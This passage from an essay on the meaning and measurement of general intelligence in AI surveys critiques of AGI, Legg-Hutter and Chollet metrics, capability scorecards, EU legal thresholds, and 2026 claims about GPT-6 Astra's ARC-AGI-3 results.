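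Even so, the claim was open to evidence. A general system built largely from methods developed for specialised tasks would count against it, and later events did put it to the test. But the editors never estimated how much specialised work contributes, or how much people believed it did, so a supporter could answer almost any example by saying they had always allowed for some contribution.

### Whether any intelligence is general

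A more basic objection is that AGI is impossible because no intelligence is general, including ours. Goertzel conceded much of this in 2011, when he wrote that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Any real system will be better at some problems than at others. But he added that some systems can be more general than others, and he had already formally defined the difference. In his 2007 talk he placed AGI between narrow AI and a "totally general" intelligence. Researchers had described the latter mathematically, but it would need more computing power than exists in the universe.

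The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argued that abilities can conflict. Because their minds are changing so fast, young children learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. This is a good argument that no mind can be best at everything at once, but a four-year-old is still more general than a chess program.

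In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, made a similar argument on a podcast. He said that humans are highly specialised and that our generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Two months later LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), describing human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities shaped by evolution.

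Their favourite example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but ordinary computers now play far better, so they ask whether he is "actually any good at chess". They answer that he is good only by human standards, and that people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots. This is a fair point about how well people play, but it has little bearing on how many things they can do, since Carlsen can also learn shogi, drive a car and give an interview. The paper also mentions echolocation as something people can't do at a high level. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, but learning it at all is impressive for a species that is supposedly specialised.

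Hassabis drew his main argument from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. Hassabis argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and so could in theory learn anything computable. In that sense, a person could match Deep Blue by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, and a person examining one a minute, without sleeping, would need nearly 70,000 years to make a single move.

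Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and theirs is the better argument. The man in Searle's Chinese room is universal in the same theoretical sense, and so, almost, is any laptop. A definition of "general" that includes a laptop with no programs installed is of little use for comparing intelligences. Running any program one is given is also much easier than finding the right one.

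Hassabis made a stronger point when he noted that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder's group hold that people adapt impressively "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but our ancestors did not need calculus or aircraft design to survive. The group could answer that computers do the calculations better, but this again concerns how well people do things, not how many different things they can learn.

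The paper's most technical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem implies that no search method does better than any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 boxes, and each box is equally likely to contain it. Whatever order you open them in, you will open 50.5 boxes on average to find the prize. You can improve on this only if prizes turn up in some places more often than in others, and then the best method depends on where those places are. The theorem rules out a method that is best for every conceivable problem, including problems with no pattern, but still allows a system that does well at all the problems people actually meet. Hassabis had accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree.

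Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each shrinks towards nothing, so we should have one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. This would follow if every task needed its own share, but one skill can help with many tasks, as learning to read helps with nearly every school subject. They accept that learning related tasks together can help, but warn that it can also do harm, which is the case where n / m falls below 1. The strength of their argument therefore depends on how often skills help each other, which has to be found by experiment.

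They test seven definitions of AGI and reject all of them. If a definition covers every computable task, they call it unfeasible. If it covers only what people can do, or only valuable work, they generally call it inconsistent, because it isn't truly general. OpenAI's definition appears twice, once under another group's name, and they reject it for a different reason each time. They take "general" to mean "totally general", a standard few definitions could meet. People usually use the word less strictly. A general store doesn't sell everything, but it sells a wider range of goods than a cheese shop.

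Goldfeder's group propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This target is close to the abilities that Pennachin and Goertzel listed in 2007, and broader than most of the definitions the group reject. Their main disagreement with advocates of AGI seems to be about whether to build one system with many skills or a collection of specialists.

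LeCun's view that people are specialised also makes it harder to discount machines. If he is right, calling a system "narrow" doesn't distinguish it from us, and a critic has to name the things that people can learn and the system can't. The view doesn't make human-level AI more remote either, since a specialised creature should be easier to match than a truly general one. LeCun did call forecasts of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", but his reason was that models trained on text can't cope with the complexity of the real world. He and his co-authors argue for measuring the speed of learning instead of using a checklist of skills. That may be a better measure, but the result will still depend on which tasks the system has to learn. They count tasks beyond human reach only if those tasks have "utility", and they leave others to decide what that means.

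## Attempts to measure generality

To test whether a system is general, someone must first specify which tasks count, how much each one counts, and what score is high enough. The most ambitious measure was meant to avoid the first choice by counting every task that a computer could set.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years before, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to measure generality in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After comparing many definitions by psychologists, they summed up intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins the coins when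 it is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

They gave each agent the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The collection includes every environment that a computer program could produce, provided that its rewards never total more than 1.
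- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, which serves as a measure of its complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so 10 bits give a weight of about a thousandth and 20 bits about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

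Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight so that agents would do better on average if they followed Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long (an invented figure), perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a very simple program that keeps a table of what it has tried in each situation and usually repeats whatever has worked best. They pointed out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless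 until people had reworked it. This reason for discounting Deep Blue does not depend on chess being easy.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not also be a practical test. They suggested estimating the score by generating environments at random and weighting the results by program length, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It is also unclear how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sight and sound, and Legg and Hutter thought that some learning programs might not score far below us.

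Counting every environment does not avoid the choice of tasks. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter measured it on an idealised computer called the reference machine. If someone picked a machine with the rules of chess built in as a single instruction, the shortest program for chess might be a few bits long, and Deep Blue's skill would count for a great deal. In 2007 Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter went further in 2015, concluding in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

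The weights are also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. This may overstate the effect, since the tiny weights of so many complex environments add up, but any single complex environment does count for almost nothing. A hospital is one such environment, and most people would care more about how a system performs there than in any number of coin games. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

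### Skill bought with data or built-in knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argued that we can measure intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks. He thought it was a mistake to look for a scale with no human reference point, and that the sensible range for now is the tasks people deal with. Within that range, he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, with no credit for the skills themselves.

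His reason was that developers can "buy" skill, either by building in their own knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet imagined a program that stores every situation it has met and, in a new one, copies the response from the most similar situation in its memory. Given enough examples, it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything unfamiliar. A real case was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

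For each task, Chollet's measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The quantities other than skill are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that information that the system contains before it starts training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training gives it, counting only what is new to the system at each step. A slow learner that needs the same lesson several times gets charged for it each time, so the total can exceed 1.
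- Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to work out, given the untrained system and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. It is zero if that program already copes with the test.

The full formula averages over a system's possible courses of training, then over all the tasks in the range, weighting each task by how much we value it. The table applies the rough version, with invented figures, to three systems that reach the same skill level, set at 1.

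| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a few examples | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Practises nearly every situation in advance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| Has the answer built in | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

All three would tie on an ordinary test, but the first gets ten times the credit of either of the others. Extra practice counts against the second system twice, because it adds to the system's experience and leaves it less to work out during the test.

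Chollet used this idea to answer people who complain about the AI effect. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill another way. In his view, those who accuse critics of moving the goalposts confuse intelligence, which is a process, with the skill it produces.

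This is a better reason for a discount than saying that a task "only needs narrow AI", because it depends on the system's history and can count for or against the system. A critic who adopts it has to credit a machine that learns many unfamiliar tasks from little practice. Chollet went further, writing that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. Such skill can still be evidence of intelligence, even if it isn't proof, and a system that did a hard task with little preparation would score high on his own formula.

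Applying the formula to a real system is much harder. The shortest program cannot be computed, a problem Legg and Hutter also faced, and even a rough estimate requires knowing how much relevant information the system has already received. Nobody knows this with any precision for a language model trained on a vast amount of text.

Chollet responded with a test designed to limit how much preparation can help, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares and what each one turns into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words or facts learned at school. They assume only what psychologists think infants start with, such as simple notions of number and shape and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Neither the system nor its developers should see the test puzzles in advance.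 Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Chollet and his collaborators launched a third version in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3, in which the system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself.

A low score on ARC is evidence of a weakness, but it is less clear how much a high score shows. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Chollet would not object much, since he offered his definition as useful and denied that it was the only true one.

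### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, rates how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of them.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better | Winograd's blocks program | ChatGPT |
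| Competent | 50th percentile | Watson | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

This scheme addresses Goertzel's complaint that "weak" was an odd label for a champion chess player, because it can rate Deep Blue near the top for performance and at the bottom for breadth. It also lets a system be general and mediocre, as ChatGPT was. But the scheme has only two degrees of breadth. In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel divided generality into five levels, from systems that do one task to systems that can do the full range of human cognitive work. They treated generality separately from how independently and effectively a system acts. More levels allow finer judgments, but it is still difficult to compare the breadth of a self-driving car with that of a chess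 program, because each can do something that the other can't.

Someone who wants to compare such systems can list their abilities one by one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did this with a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human test results. They took AGI to mean AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten domains and gave each domain ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100 and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57:

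| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The memory tests included recalling the ending of a draft novel that the user had shared the day before. A reader could have predicted from the table, but not from the word "narrow", that GPT-5 would do well with an integral and badly as an assistant that needs to remember last week's meetings.

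Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a strength can hide a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may still seem to have them if it rereads a long record of earlier conversations each time. They call this a "contortion" and argue that it will fail when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. This prediction can be tested. If such a system did the job as well as a person with a good memory, it would be hard to argue that it had a serious deficit, whatever its method.

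The choice of domains is partly a matter of judgment. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the underlying theory has 16 broad abilities and that Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones. Not all humans would score well either. The team says that a score of 100 means high proficiency in every area tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree. A deaf mathematician, for example, would lose points for auditory processing despite reasoning as well as a hearing one.

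In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, which appeared that November, took its figures from their original table. The score of 57 therefore describes a model from August 2025. It doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 fall short of the standard, or by how much.

### The cost of one weak domain

Adding up points assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose that two systems take tests in five domains. System B is brilliant but uneven and scores 90, 90, 90, 90 and 10. System C is consistent and scores 60 in each. There are several reasonable ways to reduce each set of scores to one number:

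| Method | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by five | 74 | 60 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fifth root | 58 | 60 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 10 | 60 |

B ranks higher under the first method and C under the other two, even though everyone accepts the same test results. A supporter of B and a sceptic could argue about which system is more general when their disagreement is over how much one bad score should matter.

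Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these methods as members of one family. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. B comes out ahead of C if p is above about 0.09, and C comes out ahead if it is lower.

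The right value of p depends partly on what the tasks are like. Each score can be treated as the percentage chance of completing the part of a job that uses that ability. If each job uses only one ability, and all five come up equally often, B will succeed 74% of the time and C 60%, as the arithmetic mean implies. If every job requires all five, and success in one part doesn't affect the others, the chances multiply, so B succeeds in about 6.6% of jobs and C in about 7.8%. Anyone who favours one method is therefore making an assumption about the jobs, which they can check by examining them.

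The weights matter as much as the method. B's lead in the arithmetic mean disappears if its weak domain counts for more than three-eighths of the total. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to a system's ability to sense and move, and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. If B's weak domain were movement, B would score 50 and C would still score 60. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left movement out, so their method would not have detected B's weakness.

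Fourati favours stricter methods because, he argues, a system can do no more than its weakest essential part allows. He averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced the zero for storing memories with a tiny positive number and got a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39. He also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC, where two settings of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since scores on different tests need not match, and easier puzzles would have made 58 look right.

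Some comparisons don't depend on how the domain scores are combined. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so GPT-4 cannot come out ahead under any set of weights or value of p. A sceptic could still argue that the domains are the wrong ones, but would have to name an ability on which GPT-4 was better.

A new taxonomy that DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published in March 2026 uses something like the minimum. According to Kahn, it divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and compares machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. To qualify as AGI, a system would have to reach the human median in all ten. The 2023 scheme required the relevant level on most tasks, which B might have managed. The researchers also announced a contest with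 $200,000 in prizes for better tests of the five faculties that existing tests measure worst.

Using a real sample of people is an improvement on an imagined well-educated adult, but most of the sample would fail. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be at or above the median in all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in eleven would pass. The standard may be a good target for engineers, but a machine that misses it could be as general as most people.

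### A threshold in European law

European Union officials have to decide which AI models are general before researchers agree on how to measure generality, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model", such as publishing a summary of the material used to train it. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (it doesn't specify how many), and can form part of many other systems.

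In 2025 the European Commission added a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with as much computing only to transcribe speech or play chess would not qualify, because it lacks breadth. Counting calculations is practical because a company can do it before anyone has tested the model, but the count measures the computing used in training and is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

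This threshold is far lower than any definition of AGI and does not require a model to match human abilities. A company can therefore accept that its language model is general-purpose in law while IBM's glossary classifies the same model as narrow AI. Neither is mistaken, as long as nobody takes the legal label as proof of human-level ability or the glossary's label as proof that the model does only one thing.

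### Relative to what?

Each of these measures depends on a choice of tasks, even the one that was supposed to include them all. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable. On Majumdar's account, a claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until someone specifies four things:

1. the collection of tasks;
2. how often each task comes up;
3. how to score performance;
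4. what resources the system may use, such as time, computing power and practice.

One can then define a system's generality as its average score on tasks drawn in that way. Majumdar holds that without the four specifications, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false.

A remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows why the first item matters. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had asked about AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars, and Huang added that the company needn't keep its value. Later in the conversation, Kahn reports, Huang put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. The two statements are consistent because they are about different tasks, but readers can't check the claim in a headline that announces AGI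 without naming the task.

The choice of definition can also move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Those dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap came from the same survey. Sarma and colleagues add that experts who use the same definition and evidence still disagree, so agreeing on terms would settle only part of the dispute.

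Majumdar also draws a more pessimistic conclusion, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's claim to be general. This depends on the kind of change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and someone moves 1% of the weight onto tasks that the system fails completely, its average can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system within 0.01 of the pass mark could lose its status. The danger is greater when every task changes slightly and the system fails the new versions, as MYCIN failed when the bacterial infection was cholera. Testers can find out whether a particular system is brittle in that way by varying the tasks.

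Generality can be tested, and needn't be arbitrary, even though it is relative. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the route and the speed, so no single figure describes it. But once engineers have fixed a route, anyone can drive it and measure the fuel used, and the result helps to predict what the car will use on similar roads. Someone who claims that an AI system is general can likewise publish the tasks, weights, pass mark and permitted resources before the test, and keep the particular questions secret from the developers. A sceptic who thinks the list is too easy can add tasks at that stage. If the system passes, the sceptic may still say that it isn't general in some wider sense, but should then be able to name a task outside the list that it will fail.

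## Language models and the narrow and general labels

A language model is hard to place on a list of tasks, because its makers train it mainly on one and people use it for thousands. In the main stage of training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word the probability p, it incurs a penalty of

−log₂ p.

If a language model gave the next word an even chance, the penalty is 1 bit, and if it gave the word one chance in 1,024, the penalty is 10 bits. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

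Predicting text is a narrow objective, but people write about nearly everything. A model that can add will usually receive a smaller penalty when it predicts the number after "17 + 28 =", and one that has learned some geography will do better after "The capital of Mongolia is". The objective therefore rewards almost any ability that helps to predict what people write, while a chess program's objective rewards only what helps to win at chess.

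Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks models are different because nothing cleanly separates their linguistic abilities from their reasoning. But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it, since the model might earn the reward by using memorised phrases.

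### What GPT-3 could pick up from examples

The usual method in 2020 was to take a model that had already read a great deal and train it again on thousands of examples of one task, or even hundreds of thousands. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left out the second stage. Their model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type. They tested it like this:

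1. They wrote out some solved examples of a task, usually between 10 and 100.
2. They added one unsolved example.
3. GPT-3 continued the text, and they marked the continuation as its answer.

GPT-3's parameters stayed the same, so it didn't retain what it picked up from the examples in one test for the next. On a set of trivia questions it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was a record among models that had to answer without looking anything up, including those with special training. GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. It struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

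If a task that used to take 10,000 examples now took 50, the transfer ratio n / m was about 200, which is a long way from narrow. This somewhat overstates GPT-3's generality, because models with special training usually still did better, and GPT-3's training text may have included the same kinds of task. Brown and colleagues left open whether it was learning new tasks or recognising old ones. They also looked for test questions that had leaked into the training text, and found little effect on most tests but possibly inflated scores on a few. Still, calling GPT-3 "narrow" in 2020 would have done little to help anyone predict that it would do well at trivia and badly at comprehension.

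### Narrow, or already general

After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, VentureBeat called it "narrow" intelligence still, and said that people have to reprogram or reconfigure narrow systems when the context changes even slightly. But ChatGPT's users could switch from a recipe to a tax question without anyone reprogramming it.

Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, took a very different view in March 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a team led by Sébastien Bubeck described experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and draw a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. They thought one could reasonably see it as an early and incomplete AGI. Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, the co-author of the textbook that had redefined strong and weak AI, wrote in an essay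 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The same essay described general intelligence as a matter for a "multidimensional scorecard" rather than a yes-or-no question, which makes it a little hard to see what its arrival could mean, other than scoring reasonably well on enough of the dimensions.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen had told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that instruction, judges chose it 36% of the time, so they seem to have been responding partly to its manner. Five minutes is also a short time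 to judge. But the judges could usually tell a simple program from a person, since they chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, only 23% of the time.

Some writers went on using the older label:

- Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, describe chatbots as "proficient at one thing", which is predicting words from other words.
- El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call generative AI a form of narrow AI, and list "text processing" beside chess as one of the precise tasks that narrow AI performs.
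- Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer that IBM updated in July 2026, say that "narrow AI" describes "nearly all current AI". They hold that even GPT-4 is limited to functions "adjacent to its main task" of predicting the next word.

These descriptions count tasks by the form of the output, so a novelist, a mathematician and a lawyer who drafts contracts all do the same task because they all produce text. Any job that someone can do in writing is "adjacent" to predicting words, so a model could learn every such job and remain narrow. The descriptions also leave out the further training that companies now give their models, such as the reasoning training behind the model that refuted Erdős. Bergmann and Downie do make one claim that anyone can check, that such models can't also learn to drive a car, and it is more informative about a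 language model's limits than the word "narrow".

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment that reached the opposite conclusion, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues assumed that humans have general intelligence and argued that, on a fair comparison, some machines now have it too "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They also criticised hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved. They were right to object, because evidence cannot refute such a hypothesis. But their objection does not apply to a sceptic who names a particular failure in advance and sticks to it.

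*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticized some details of the argument and concluded that the answer might be yes in one sense and no in another. Another objection was that the comparison treats people and models as two black boxes, although engineers built the models and know the principle they work on. Searle gave a similar reason for no longer attributing a mind to the robot once he knew about its program. The objection is weak against a claim about ability, because someone can know that a model works by predicting text without knowing which theorems it can prove.

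### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing".

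Three days after the release, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised another 400,000 of the chips that his company, Nvidia, sells for AI. In March he had at least accepted a criterion, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that he didn't mention it this time. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

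Brockman could have used either of OpenAI's two definitions of AGI. The company's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere OpenAI speaks of systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that the first definition depends on what societies choose to pay for, while the second leaves open which humans are meant and what the systems are smarter at. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

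The most informative evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the test in which a system must work out the goal of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two ways of connecting the model to the games.

| | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps from one request to the next | Notes it chooses to write | Its reasoning, condensed when it gets long |
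| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the best run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |
| Range over six levels of reasoning effort | 17.5% to 62.7% | 96.7% to 99.9% |

With the standard set-up, Astra was like a person who forgets everything between turns except what is in a notebook. The people who played the games for comparison could remember earlier turns, so the second set-up is arguably closer to theirs. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard set-up, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with the standard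 set-up and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

ARC Prize had also tested the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The organisers had expected that even a successful machine would need many more actions than a person. They now reported that this was still true of brute-force search programs but not of the leading models.

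ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to the result. The test's games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs each new version of the test to measure whatever gap remains between AI and humans. If its designers tried hard to find such a gap and couldn't, that would be better evidence of AGI than a high score on any one version.

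The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over many years. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a program must produce something its designers can't explain. It noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed parts of general intelligence. One of the older proposals is the coffee test, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who observed that a machine would have to know a good deal about kitchens, drawers and cups to make coffee.

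OpenAI reported uneven scores for Astra. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These scores don't show that Astra is worse at using computers than at mathematics, because the designers of each test decided how hard to make it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. He may be right, but his claim can't be tested until somebody lists those things.

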